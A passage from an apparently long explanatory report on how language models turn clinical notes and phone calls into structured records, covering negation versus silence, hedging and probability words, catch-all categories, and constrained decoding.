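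In a sample of 6,500 summaries that included those 1,500, Murin counted 24,523 disagreements between the small model's answers to different prompts. In 68.6% of them, one prompt led to "no" and another to "not documented", and merging those two values removed all of these disagreements. Another 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented". Only 1.9% were contradictions between "yes" and "no".

All three prompts included an explicit instruction to treat silence as "not documented", not as "no". In early tests, the questionnaire still produced too many denials, for instance of cognitive impairment. Murin had the larger model rewrite it, and the new version included a warning that an uncomplicated stay or a routine discharge is not a denial of complications. The rewrite cut the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75. The kappas in the table were measured after this rewrite, so an untested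 prompt may well do worse.

The effect of model size also varied widely between fields, which the medians don't show. Moving from the small model to the large one raised the kappa for cognitive impairment by 42 percentage points and for financial hardship by 36, but lowered it for acute kidney injury by 40 and for a palliative care consultation by 38. When "no" and "not documented" were merged, the larger model scored higher on those last two fields as well, by 6 and 9 points. So its answers mostly agreed across prompts on whether a kidney injury was present, but differed on whether the note contained a denial or no mention of one. One passage in the paper attributes this disagreement to the small model, which doesn't fit the figures.

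Some of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts. The evidence-first prompt requires "no" when a note mentions a "palliative approach" without a consultation. The other two specify only that such a mention does not count, which leaves the model to choose between "no" and "not documented". For delirium in a patient with no known dementia, those two prompts require "no" under cognitive impairment, while the evidence-first prompt accepts either value. A model that followed each prompt exactly could give different answers for the same note.

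Models can also record something as normal when it was never mentioned. Murin's schema had a field for mental status with the values "intact", "mildly impaired", "confused" and "not documented". The prompts agreed on this field in 95% to 97% of summaries. Where they differed, the questionnaire prompt often recorded "intact" and the evidence-first prompt "not documented".

### Reasons for admission

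The model also had to choose the main reason for each admission from 47 tags. None of these tags stands for a denial, so the choice is between categories. Rewording the prompt changed the main reason in roughly one in eight summaries with GPT-5.4, and in 26% to 32% with GPT-5.4 nano. Switching between the two models while keeping the same prompt changed it in 46% to 48%.

Many of the changes involved vague categories. The small model put 44% of its tags into "other" or a catch-all such as "other cardiac", compared with 26% for the large model. Changing the small model's prompt often switched a tag between a specific category and a catch-all, such as "obstetric" and "other", but rarely affected tags for sharply defined conditions, such as a blood clot in the lung. Murin concludes that an organisation should treat a change of model as a change to its data and repeat its checks, even if the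 prompt stays the same.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

No human labelled Murin's summaries, so the study shows how stable the answers are, not how often they are right. Suppose that out of 100 summaries, 20 report shock, 10 deny it and 70 don't mention it. With every prompt, a model writes "yes" for the first 20 and "no" for the other 80. The answers agree perfectly across prompts, so kappa is 1, yet 70 of the 100 values are wrong. If an analyst then merges "no" with "not documented", all 100 values count as correct, but the model has not improved. The merged schema just no longer separates summaries that deny shock from those that don't mention it.

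Merging categories tends to raise agreement in any task, as Murin points out, so the rise in kappa after merging doesn't prove that models fail to understand what it means when a speaker doesn't mention something. The pattern of disagreements is stronger evidence, because over two thirds were between "no" and "not documented" and hardly any were between "yes" and "no".

Murin compared some answers with the hospital's billing codes. For acute kidney injury, the model's answers and the codes agreed fairly well (κ of 0.77 to 0.78). But because billing codes list only what a patient has, they can support a "yes" but can't show whether a "no" should have been "not documented".

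Whether the distinction is worth keeping depends on how the record is used. The clinic's booking software only checks for a "yes", so it would treat "no" and "not mentioned" alike. A nurse who uses the same record to decide what to ask next needs to know which one it was. For fields where these values prove unstable, Murin suggests merging "no" and "not mentioned" or asking in a separate field whether the note addressed the subject.

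### Denials that resist a yes or no

Clinical notes often say that a patient "denies" something, which reports what the patient said and not necessarily what the patient has. One Brazilian note from de Jesus and colleagues says the patient denies diabetes but also lists long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, and a blood sugar result consistent with the disease. GPT-4o mini, Llama 8B and Qwen-32B recorded diabetes, which the researchers counted as correct. DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral-8x7B recorded none. All five are older models, but the same choice arises with newer ones. "Yes" is the better answer if the field is for the patient's condition, but only "no" is faithful if it is for the patient's own account.

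When a negation follows a list, it can also be unclear which items it covers. Yoshihara and colleagues found that many of the language models' errors came from notes such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative." This could mean that the patient has neither symptom, or that the patient has diarrhoea but no nausea. They believe even experts would struggle to agree on such cases. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2, both from 2024, but even a better model can't recover what the note leaves unclear. A voice agent can still ask the caller.

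Two negations in one sentence may cancel out only partly. Chapman and colleagues' error analysis includes "no vomiting without having the cough", which ConText recorded as a denial of vomiting. The patient does vomit, but only when coughing, so the i2b2 class would be "conditional". ConText also wrongly recorded "patient does not know if she has a fever" as a denial. Both "no" and "not mentioned" are wrong here, because the patient mentioned fever but didn't know whether she had it. A form needs a separate "doesn't know" value to record this answer.

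All of these tests used notes by clinicians, who have usually settled what the patient meant before they write. A telephone agent has to handle callers who correct themselves mid-sentence, as the harness caller does with "No chest pain, well, not today." ConText's rules would negate "chest pain" at the word "No" and leave the time at its default, "recent". In the 2007 system, a condition counted as historical only if it had begun at least 14 days before the visit, so a denial for one day would look the same as a denial for the past two weeks. ConText's word lists include "today", but only as a term that ends the scope of triggers such as "history" or "father", so it would not limit the denial to that day.

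A language model can record the correction if the schema has a place for it, such as a second field for the period that the denial covers. If the schema allows only "yes", "no" and "not mentioned", then "no" makes the denial stronger than it was, "not mentioned" discards it, and "yes" records a pain that the caller has only hinted at.

Answers to negative questions can be ambiguous. If an agent asks "You haven't had any chest pain?", an English speaker who says "no" usually means there has been none, but "yes" could mean "yes, I have" or "yes, that's right". In Japanese, the usual word for yes, *hai*, would normally confirm that there has been no pain. The extraction model therefore needs the exact wording of the question as well as the reply, and must apply the conventions of the caller's language. An agent that asks "Have you had any chest pain?" avoids most of this ambiguity.

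## Hedges and degrees of certainty

A field that separates "no" from "not mentioned" still can't record "I don't think so". People often hedge like this. *Hedged testimony*, a philosophy paper, cites a measured rate of one hedge every fifteen seconds in some settings. At that rate, a five-minute call to a clinic would contain about twenty hedges.

### Hedging the content or the commitment

The linguist George Lakoff made the term "hedge" popular. In *Hedges* (1973), he applied it to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". His list includes "sort of", "technically" and "very", but not "maybe" or "I think", because he was interested in how well something fits a category. In his example, where every man's height is known, a man of 5'7" is tall to degree 0.3, a man of 5'11" to degree 0.8 and a man of 6'3" to degree 1. "Sort of tall" fits men of middling height best and doesn't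 fit men who are really tall.

"I think" and "maybe" weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing the claim itself. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied how doctors in a children's intensive-care unit talked to one another. They called hedges of this kind *shields* and distinguished them from *approximators*, which blur the content of the claim. Wellner (2023), in *Towards a taxonomy of hedging devices in Standard German*, sets out the four subtypes of these hedges, shown here with invented examples.

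| Type | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptor (approximator) | The case is close to a typical one, but not quite | "I sort of blacked out" |
| Rounder (approximator) | The true value lies somewhere near the stated one | "I blacked out for about a minute" |
| Plausibility shield | The speaker has doubts | "I think I blacked out" |
| Attribution shield | Someone else is responsible for the claim | "My wife says I blacked out" |

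A record that contains only "blacked out" makes all four statements stronger, but a certainty field would help with only some of them. If a caller is completely sure that he *sort of* blacked out, a certainty of 100% would be correct, but "blacked out" would still overstate what happened.

According to van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse*, a plain statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true, and a hedge such as the shield "I think" suspends that signal. He tests this by putting "I don't know, but" in front of a sentence. "I don't know, but the monstera wilted" sounds contradictory, whereas "I don't know, but I think the monstera wilted" is fine.

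The same words can be a hedge in answer to one question but not another. "I think the monstera wilted" is a hedged answer to "Which plant wilted?" but a direct answer to "Do you think the monstera wilted?" The wording of a voice agent's questions therefore matters. A caller who answers "Do you think you passed out?" with "No, I don't think I did" has fully answered the question, but the question was about his opinion and the clinic's field is about what happened.

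### Vagueness, politeness, reports and known odds

The harness caller's "My brother had a heart thing" is vague rather than hedged. *Vague Language from a Pragmatic Perspective* (2022) gives the example "Many friends attended her birthday party", where "many" could mean 20 or 200. Hersh and Caramazza's *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language* describes the boundary of such a word as a region where it gradually stops applying. The caller may have no doubt that his brother had heart trouble, so asking him "Are you sure?" would achieve little, but asking what kind of trouble it was might resolve the vagueness.

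Vagueness and doubt are easy to confuse because both can be written as a number between 0 and 1. In Lakoff's example, a man measured at 5'11" is tall to degree 0.8, which describes how well the word "tall" fits his known height. If a speaker gives an 80% probability that a man is over six feet, the man has a definite height, and the number describes the speaker's doubt about it.

People also hedge to be polite. A caller who says "I was wondering if I could maybe see someone today" is probably sure they want an appointment. Software that scored every "maybe" as 50% would wrongly record the caller as undecided.

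Naming a source doesn't always express doubt. In Wellner's example, "According to Zadeh, logic is fuzzy", the writer may just be following citation rules. But in conversation, a report often does work as a hedge. Van Elswyk points out that "Theresa said that the monstera wilted" is a less firm answer than "The monstera wilted", even though it doesn't mention the speaker's own doubts. If the speaker adds "And she is right", the hedge disappears.

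A caller who says "The surgeon told me there's a one in ten risk" is making a definite claim about a known probability. The record should give the risk as 10% and attribute that figure to the surgeon. Even so, the surgeon may believe the risk is higher or lower. Many tools for explaining risk are built on the assumption that doctors want to pass on accurate numbers, so Mellers (2021) asked physicians both for their own probability estimates and for the ones they would give to patients and colleagues.

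### Whose uncertainty belongs in the field?

When a caller says "my wife says I went blank, maybe twice", the "maybe" could express his wife's uncertainty or his own. It most naturally applies to "twice", so she may be sure that he went blank and unsure how often. But he may have added the "maybe" himself because he doesn't remember what she told him. The transcript doesn't show which is right, but the agent could find out by asking one more question.

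The caller also leaves open whether he believes her. He has just said he doesn't think he passed out, so he may be disagreeing with her. Or he may be deferring to her, because someone who loses consciousness is a poor witness to it. Averaging the two accounts into "50% likely" would hide that two people with different evidence disagree, which a doctor would want to know.

Uncertainty can also come from the software. A speech recogniser can assign low confidence to its transcription, and an extraction model can assign low confidence to its interpretation of the transcript.

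| Who is uncertain | About what | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The caller | Whether he passed out | "I don't think" |
| The wife, or the caller | How often he went blank | "maybe" |
| The caller | Whether his wife is right | Unclear from "my wife says" |
| The recogniser | Whether he said "maybe twice" | The quality of the audio |
| The extraction model | Which value fits his words | The model's own scores |

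A model's confidence that the caller said "maybe" is not the caller's confidence in what he said. The two can be combined, but only with a separate judgement about what the words mean. If E is the event and w stands for each thing the caller may have said, then

P(E | audio) = Σ P(w | audio) × P(E | w)

where the sum runs over all the possible wordings. Suppose the recogniser gives 95% to "maybe twice" and 5% to a plain "twice". Suppose also that a nurse would put the chance of two blank spells at 50% after hearing "maybe twice" and at 90% after hearing "twice". The chance of two spells is then 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 52%. A record that read "two spells, confidence 95%" would badly mislead her. Better audio would make it worse, because the recogniser's score would approach 100% while the chance of two spells fell to 50%.

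A score from the extraction model has the same problem. In the earlier example of constrained decoding, "false" got 75% of the probability for chest pain only because the grammar had ruled out "not today", so the figure does not measure how sure the caller was. In *NRR-Phi*, Saito (2026) proposes storing competing readings of a text as separate weighted entries, and cautions that the confidence score a model returns with each reading is not a calibrated measure of how plausible that reading is.

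A field about a symptom should record how certain the person making the claim was, and name that person. Uncertainty about whether the software transcribed the words correctly belongs in a separate field, because staff can resolve it by replaying the audio. Replaying the audio won't help if the caller himself was unsure, so someone has to ask him more questions or examine him.

### Sherman Kent's scale

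In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on it at the CIA's Office of National Estimates, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A senior reader at the State Department had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

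Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, proposed a fixed scale with five steps:

| Term | Probability | Margin | Some accepted synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | highly likely |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | likely, we believe |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | unlikely, we doubt, we believe that … not |
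| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | |

This scale gives no number for "possible", "might" or "perhaps". Kent wanted analysts to reserve these words for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds they couldn't estimate. Applied to the harness caller, the scale would turn "I don't think I've passed out" into a roughly 30% chance that he had, and would assign no probability to "maybe twice".

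Kent's colleagues never adopted a fixed vocabulary, and other scales gave the same words different values. A declassified CIA document compares Kent's chart with another project's results, in which "probable" corresponded to Kent's "chances better than even".

### How far people agree

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers about phrases that express degrees of certainty. For each phrase, they chose a number from 0 to 100, in steps of ten, or marked the phrase as unsuitable for a number. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common answer.

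| Phrase | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% |
| Might | 50 | 66% |
| Believe | 70 | 55% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% |

Wark recorded the mean when someone marked several neighbouring numbers, so the 50 for "possibly" could reflect a range as wide as 10 to 90 as well as even odds. At least a fifth of respondents refused to put any number on "reportedly", the phrase on the list closest to "my wife says". Policy officers gave lower numbers than analysts, which suggests that writers and readers can differ systematically.

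These respondents worked with such phrases professionally, and the phrases did not include "maybe" or "I think". *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), a University of Illinois survey of mostly undergraduates, gives the range of the middle half of the answers next to each median. This is less misleading than a single number because it shows how much people differ.

### Ranking the hedges in radiology reports

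In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) used language models to put hedges on a scale of certainty. They started with 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which earlier annotators had labelled every finding definite or tentative. The annotators had marked only 1.2% of mentions of a collapsed lung as tentative, but nearly half of the mentions of pneumonia.

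Asking experts to give each phrase a number had proved unreliable in earlier studies because radiologists interpreted the phrases so differently. Rabaey and colleagues asked for comparisons instead:

1. Gemini picked out the words that expressed doubt about each of 2,066 tentative findings. The researchers kept the 42 phrases that came up at least ten times. The most common were "or", "likely" and "may".
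2. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and MedGemma) compared every pair of phrases ten times, each time in different sentences from real reports. They chose the sentence that made the finding sound more certain, with the name of the finding hidden.
3. TrueSkill, an algorithm that ranks video-game players by their wins and losses, turned the results into a score for each phrase. "Most likely" came top with 43.44 and "less likely" came last with 7.07.
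4. Two radiologists read ten sentences for each of these two phrases and estimated how probable the finding was. Their averages were 83.9% and 17.0%.
5. The researchers fitted a curve through these two points to convert any score into a probability.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089 × (μ − 24.89)))

where μ is the score. A score of 24.89 gives exactly 50%, and a score of 30 gives about 61%.

To score each tentative finding, the models then compared its whole sentence with sentences containing the ranked phrases, since "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" can differ in strength. The resulting probabilities ran from 10% to 89% and averaged 46%. The i2b2 label "possible", which the systems in the previous section had trouble assigning, would put that whole range into one class.

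To check the ranking, two radiologists and four other doctors judged 50 pairs of phrases. On average they agreed with it on 78% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Agreement ranged from 66% for a general practitioner to 86% for an internist. The doctors seem to have agreed more with one another than with the ranking. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was 0.72. That implies about 86% agreement if chance would give 50%.

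So the models put hedges in roughly the order that doctors would. The test didn't cover the probabilities, which depend on two radiologists' estimates for two phrases and on the assumed shape of the curve between them. Each probability estimates how certain a sentence sounds. A radiologist can sound certain and be wrong, so the study doesn't show that a finding scored at 46% is present in 46% of patients.

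### Findings the radiologist left out

Rabaey and colleagues also tried to model uncertainty that a report doesn't express. A radiologist who writes "congestive heart failure" may not bother to add that the heart is enlarged. A reader of the structured record then can't tell whether the heart was normal or the radiologist left out the enlargement.

For 14 common diagnoses, a radiologist and an AI researcher listed the findings that usually come with each, and another radiologist and an oncologist revised the lists. A finding qualified if it was present in more than 80% of cases with the diagnosis. Software then added the missing findings to every record that contained one of the diagnoses, which increased the number of findings by a third. It added nothing when a diagnosis was denied, because "no pneumonia" doesn't imply that the lungs are clear. Where an addition contradicted the original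 report, the report took precedence.

Each added finding gets the same certainty as its diagnosis, and this can strengthen the claim. If a radiologist is definite about heart failure, the software adds a definite enlarged heart, although the experts' rule required only a likelihood above 80%. The arithmetic for tentative diagnoses is also too simple, as Rabaey and colleagues acknowledge. Take a diagnosis with a probability of 60% and a finding that accompanies it 80% of the time. The probability of the finding is

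0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × r = 0.48 + 0.4r

where r is how often the finding occurs without the diagnosis. Depending on r, the answer lies anywhere between 48% and 88%, but the software would enter 60%.

The six doctors who checked the ranking of phrases did not check these additions, and comparing them with the X-rays remains future work. Such additions may help train an image classifier, but in a record of what somebody said they would be fabrications, even when they are probably true. If a caller mentions asthma and the software enters "wheezing: yes", a nurse will assume the caller reported wheezing.

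### What a model means by "possibly"

Models also hedge in their own answers. Earlier studies judged these hedges by human standards and found that they reflected the models' confidence poorly. But a model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan's *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested 13 models for this consistency in May 2026, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

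Researchers estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 5 out of 20 did, the confidence was 75%. They then defined the value of "I think" for that model as its average confidence across all the sentences where it used the phrase.

These values were fairly stable within one set of questions but less so between sets. For GPT-5, the average gap between a phrase's value and the model's actual confidence was 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on a different set. The phrases' values were also close together, so the choice of phrase conveyed little.

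Most models seemed to keep their phrases in a consistent order, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. When they removed unhedged sentences, the correlation between orders fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but stayed at about 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B.

Although this experiment doesn't measure how well models understand a caller's "maybe", it matters for free-text fields. If a model writes "possibly two blank spells" in one, the reader can't tell whether the doubt is the caller's or the model's. If it is the model's, "possibly" doesn't indicate a fixed degree of certainty.

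### Should a form store a probability?

If the only alternative is a yes-or-no field, there is a strong case for replacing hedges with numbers. A plain "no" amounts to a probability of zero. On Kent's scale, "I don't think I've passed out" means a probability between 20% and 40%, so storing 30% would be wrong by at most ten points and storing "no" by at least twenty. Software can also sort and compare numbers far more easily than phrases.

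It depends, however, on speakers and readers attaching similar numbers to the same words. Wark's analysts gave similar numbers for "probably" but not for "believe" or "possibly", which are closer to how callers talk. The radiology study suggests that people agree more easily on the order of such words than on numbers for them, but knowing that "probably" is stronger than "maybe" doesn't give a value for either.

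The numbers would also have to hold in different contexts. Wark found that, for several phrases, the most common reading in context was within ten points of the most common reading out of context. He called this check inconclusive because it used only one sentence per phrase, and all the sentences came from intelligence documents. On the telephone, whether "I think" is a hedge can depend on the question alone, and a polite "maybe" may express no doubt. A fixed table of words and numbers can't account for such differences. A language model that reads the whole conversation might, but none of the studies described here compared a model's numbers with what the speakers meant.

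Finally, anyone who uses the record has to understand what kind of number a stored probability is. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision", and Kent partly conceded the danger. He had first tried a scale with eleven steps but gave it up because the distinctions were too fine for the evidence. A 0.30 stored on its own in a database is worse, because it looks the same whether it came from a caller's "I don't think so", a surgeon's risk estimate or a recogniser's score. Storing a range, the caller's words and a label for whose estimate it is would remove much of that confusion.

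A range doesn't help when the speaker has no odds in mind. Recording "maybe twice" as 50% implies that the caller or his wife considered two spells about as likely as not, when they may have had no idea. Kent solved this by leaving "possible" without a number, and a form that stores probabilities also needs a value meaning that no probability was given.

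## Details that fit no field

The caller with the work harness is certain of the trigger ("It only happens when I wear my work harness"), but the clinic's form offers only exertion, standing, none and other. Even if the form recorded every degree of doubt, it would have no place for the harness.

### Atypical details and rare values

A detail is *atypical* relative to a schema when no permitted value of any field expresses it, however common the detail is in life. Roughly one person in ten is left-handed, but that fact is atypical on a form with no field for handedness. Even a very rare detail can fit a schema exactly. For example, a hospital that uses the American version of the International Classification of Diseases can record an orca bite because the classification has a code for it.

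One way to tell a model's mistake from a problem with the schema is to imagine a careful nurse who hears the whole call and fills in the same form. If the nurse can enter the detail and the model didn't, the model made a mistake that a better model might avoid. If the nurse can't enter it either, the problem is in the schema, and the best any model can do is choose "other". Adding "tight clothing or equipment" to the list of triggers would let the form record the harness under a listed value. But a clinic can't add a value for everything, and short forms have advantages, so some details will always fall outside the list.

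"Other" is also available only where the form already has a field on the subject. If the caller mentioned that he drives a lorry for a living, a doctor would want to know, but the form has no field about work or driving.

Benchmarks tend not to count these losses. According to *ExtractBench*, a benchmark built from enterprise documents, a document usually holds more than the schema asks for, but the task is only to fill the schema's fields correctly. A different benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, counts an omission when the reference record has a value that the model's record lacks. A fact without a field has no reference value, so a model could leave out the harness and still get full marks.

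### Filling a field without an answer

If a field is required and no permitted value fits, the model still has to enter something. Instructions in the prompt are a weak defence against invented values. When fields were required, an instruction meant to prevent them made no difference for four of the six models Usman tested.

Some prompts tell the model how to guess. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which models extract data from images, uses a prompt that covers required fields whose value the model can't find. If the schema has no default, the model should enter the first value on the field's list. The first trigger on the clinic's list is "exertion", so this rule would produce a false entry whatever the caller had talked about. In text fields the model should enter "#", which a reader can at least recognise as a placeholder.

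A minimum list length has a similar effect. *Padding to k* (2026) gives the example of an email that contains one request and a schema that requires at least three. When a document held fewer items than the minimum, open-weight models padded the list, mostly with real text from the document, such as a sign-off. This fabrication is hard to catch by checking *evidence spans*, the exact words from which the model filled each field, because the words are in the document even though they aren't requests.

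Small models may also fill a whole record with a standard-looking answer. In *Stan*, Furst and Venkateshwaran (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B list the questions asked in 35 thermodynamics lectures. For 26 lectures, it returned exactly eight questions each, with made-up times, that read more like a study guide than a record of the class. For five others, it returned between 64 and 108. The pattern disappeared when the researchers asked first for candidate questions with exact quotes and then for a selection from them.

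A language model learns to predict likely text, so it might also favour the usual reading of an odd remark. People mention exertion alongside blackouts far more often than they mention harnesses, and a model that followed this pattern would enter "exertion" even with "other" on the list. There is little direct evidence that models do this when filling in forms. The closest is a small preliminary test by Rafi and colleagues, who used interviews about five computer science papers. They give "94.3% accuracy" becoming "high accuracy" as a typical loss. When they extracted data from one interview ten times with different randomness settings, a limitation that the author had mentioned appeared in only seven of the results. Human raters judged the main contributions to be 85% to 90% accurate, but detailed methods and statistics only 60% to 70%. These models replaced specific statements with general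 ones, which is not quite the same as replacing an unusual fact with a common one.

### Constrained decoding, token by token

Constrained decoding can add errors of its own, because it checks each token without looking ahead. At each step the software discards the forbidden tokens, as in the chest pain example, and divides the model's probabilities P for the rest by their total, Z. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the resulting probability of a complete permitted answer *y* with T tokens as

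P_C(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Suppose the clinic adds "work stress" to its list of triggers. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Value | No grammar | Grammar applied at each token | Forbidden answers removed as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| work harness | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| other | 28% | 28% | 70% |
| exertion | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| work stress | 2% | 62% | 5% |

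At the first step, the grammar blocks nothing because "work" begins a permitted value, so "work" keeps its 62% probability. At the second step, the grammar forbids "harness" and leaves "stress" as the only continuation, so "stress" gets 100%. The software will usually record "work stress", even though the model originally gave that answer a probability of 2%.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) call this kind of masking myopic in *The Format Tax*. Other researchers have designed methods that approximate the last column of the table, because computing it exactly is intractable for real models.

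A program that checks records against the schema would accept "work stress". Without the grammar, the model would most often have written "work harness". The program would have rejected that record, but a person could have found the true answer in it.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured how often valid records are wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone, turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid, whether the prompt asked for the format or the decoder enforced it, but 91.5% were correct with the prompt alone and only 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the additional errors were wrong durations. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model entered 180 minutes, though it got the date, time, attendee and topic right.

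A model can return valid JSON even when it has received only part of the transcript. In Furst and Venkateshwaran's first runs, a default setting cut each lecture transcript to about its first 15%. The model still returned plausible records, often in valid JSON, and some contained invented exam problems. The only outward sign of the truncation was that each analysis took about two seconds instead of sixty.

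### The dispute over format and accuracy

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether demanding a format makes models less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a set format. It compared three methods: a provider's enforced JSON mode, instructions in the prompt, and a two-step process in which the model answers in ordinary language and then converts its answer. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed these evaluations on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. Nguyen and colleagues summarise the objection as being that the constrained and unconstrained settings were compared unfairly.

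Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. In six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while enforcement accounted for 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it before any enforcement. Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format.

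Nguyen and colleagues went further in October 2026 and proved that enforcement can't make the correct answer less likely if the grammar permits that answer and the prompt and expected format stay the same. The proof follows from the formula above, because no Z can be greater than 1 and so dividing by the Zs can't lower the probability of a permitted answer. In the table, for example, "other" stays at 28%. In tests on maths problems and letter puzzles with open-weight models, enforcement consistently matched or beat free output. The largest gains, of up to 17.4%, came from telling the decoder something about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters.

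Ray's calendar result is hard to reconcile with this proof. All the entries were valid even without enforcement, so the grammar should have changed little, other things being equal. The loss may have occurred because the grammar imposed an order or spacing of fields that the model wouldn't have chosen. Enforcement doesn't hurt every small model, since SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate with it in Ray's broader set of tasks.

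The size of the form also seems to matter. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared free step-by-step answers with a long JSON form that asked for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same with free answers (89.3%) as with the form (88.7%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with the form, and GPT-4o mini from 62.3% to 34.3%.

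Fan traces most of Haiku's fall to answers that ran out of space before they were finished, which may explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model on competition maths. The length of the form may therefore have caused more of the loss than JSON did. In a further test with GPT-4o mini, asking for valid JSON without any particular fields lowered accuracy by 9 points, which could have been chance, while the long form lowered it by 26. A stronger model can also lose accuracy if the problems are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems.

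The findings on the remedy are much more consistent. When Fan let the models reason freely and then convert the result to JSON, Haiku recovered about 80% of its lost accuracy and GPT-4o mini about 87%. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the loss this way.

Most of these tests used maths, logic and science questions, which require more reasoning than finding a symptom in a telephone call, so a strong current model filling in a four-field form probably loses little accuracy to the format itself. But every question in these tests had a correct answer that fitted the format. Nguyen and colleagues' proof depends on this, and they point out that it can fail when the constraint rules out the correct answer because of its meaning. An atypical detail is such a case. If "work harness" is the true trigger and the grammar excludes it, better decoding cannot put it in the record.

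### Catch-all categories

Classification systems usually include an entry like "other" for such cases. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star call these entries *residual categories* in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems that includes the International Classification of Diseases. They think the categories are useful because a doctor who isn't sure why a patient died can choose one instead of naming a precise cause and giving a false impression of knowledge. But a doctor in a hurry can also choose one, and the death certificate won't show whether the doctor was unsure or rushed.

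The value "other" in the clinic's trigger field is just as ambiguous, because the caller may have named a trigger that isn't on the list, or the model may have missed one that is. The choice of model also matters, since Murin's smaller model used catch-all tags far more often than the larger one.

Recording cases as "other" also hides what they have in common. If a badly designed harness made fifty workers black out, the clinic would count fifty more calls under "other", just as it would if the fifty callers had unrelated triggers.

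### Asking what "other" means

Unlike a paper form, a voice agent can ask the caller to explain. OpenResearch's *Can AI Help Surveys Keep Up with How People Work Today?* (2026) describes a trial of this in an employment survey. In earlier rounds, many participants had chosen "other" even though their descriptions suggested that an existing category might apply. Some had chosen a category that didn't fit, such as drivers who called themselves employees although their ride-hailing platforms treat drivers as independent contractors.

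In the pilot, participants described their situation to a chatbot running on GPT-4o and then answered multiple-choice questions in the same window. When someone answered "other" or gave an answer outside the list, the model could ask a fixed number of follow-up questions to find an existing category that fitted or to record why none did. Of the 2,120 people who took the survey, 1,396 (65.8%) chose the chat version.

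Participants described plenty of work that standard categories handle badly. One received money from a state programme for looking after a disabled relative, but described this only as "taking care of family". Another did relatives' hair and charged them when they had the money. A third ran a nonprofit full time without pay, which a standard survey would probably have counted as not working.

OpenResearch gives no figure for how often the follow-up questions turned an "other" into a specific category, or how often the new category was right. The pilot therefore supports using follow-up questions to learn about atypical details, but not yet to fit them into a form. The model also missed some obvious chances to ask, generally accepting incomes that were almost certainly on the wrong time scale, such as a monthly figure given as a yearly one. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might do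 better.

A follow-up question can also make the record worse. If an agent asks the harness caller "Does it come on with effort?", he may well agree, because he works hard while wearing the harness. The record would then change from "other", which is vague but true, to "exertion", which is specific but may be false. An open question, such as "What were you doing just before?", is less likely to mislead him, but the record still needs a field that can hold his answer.

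### Overflow fields

A schema can provide a place for such answers with an *overflow field*, which holds free text about anything that fits nowhere else. Li (2026), in *User as Code*, tested one in the memory of a personal assistant. The system works in two steps:

1. Gemini 3 Flash reads each conversation and writes down every fact as a separate sentence. The system never deletes these sentences.
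2. The model periodically turns the whole list into typed fields, such as dates, jobs and allergies, and puts facts that are hard to type into free-text notes.

Li audited the second step on five long conversations, which had produced 10,273 facts. The notes held 423 entries for material that fitted no typed field. Only 18 facts (0.18%) counted as lost, all from the conversation with the most facts. They were minor, such as that a man named Tim found it tough to learn German.

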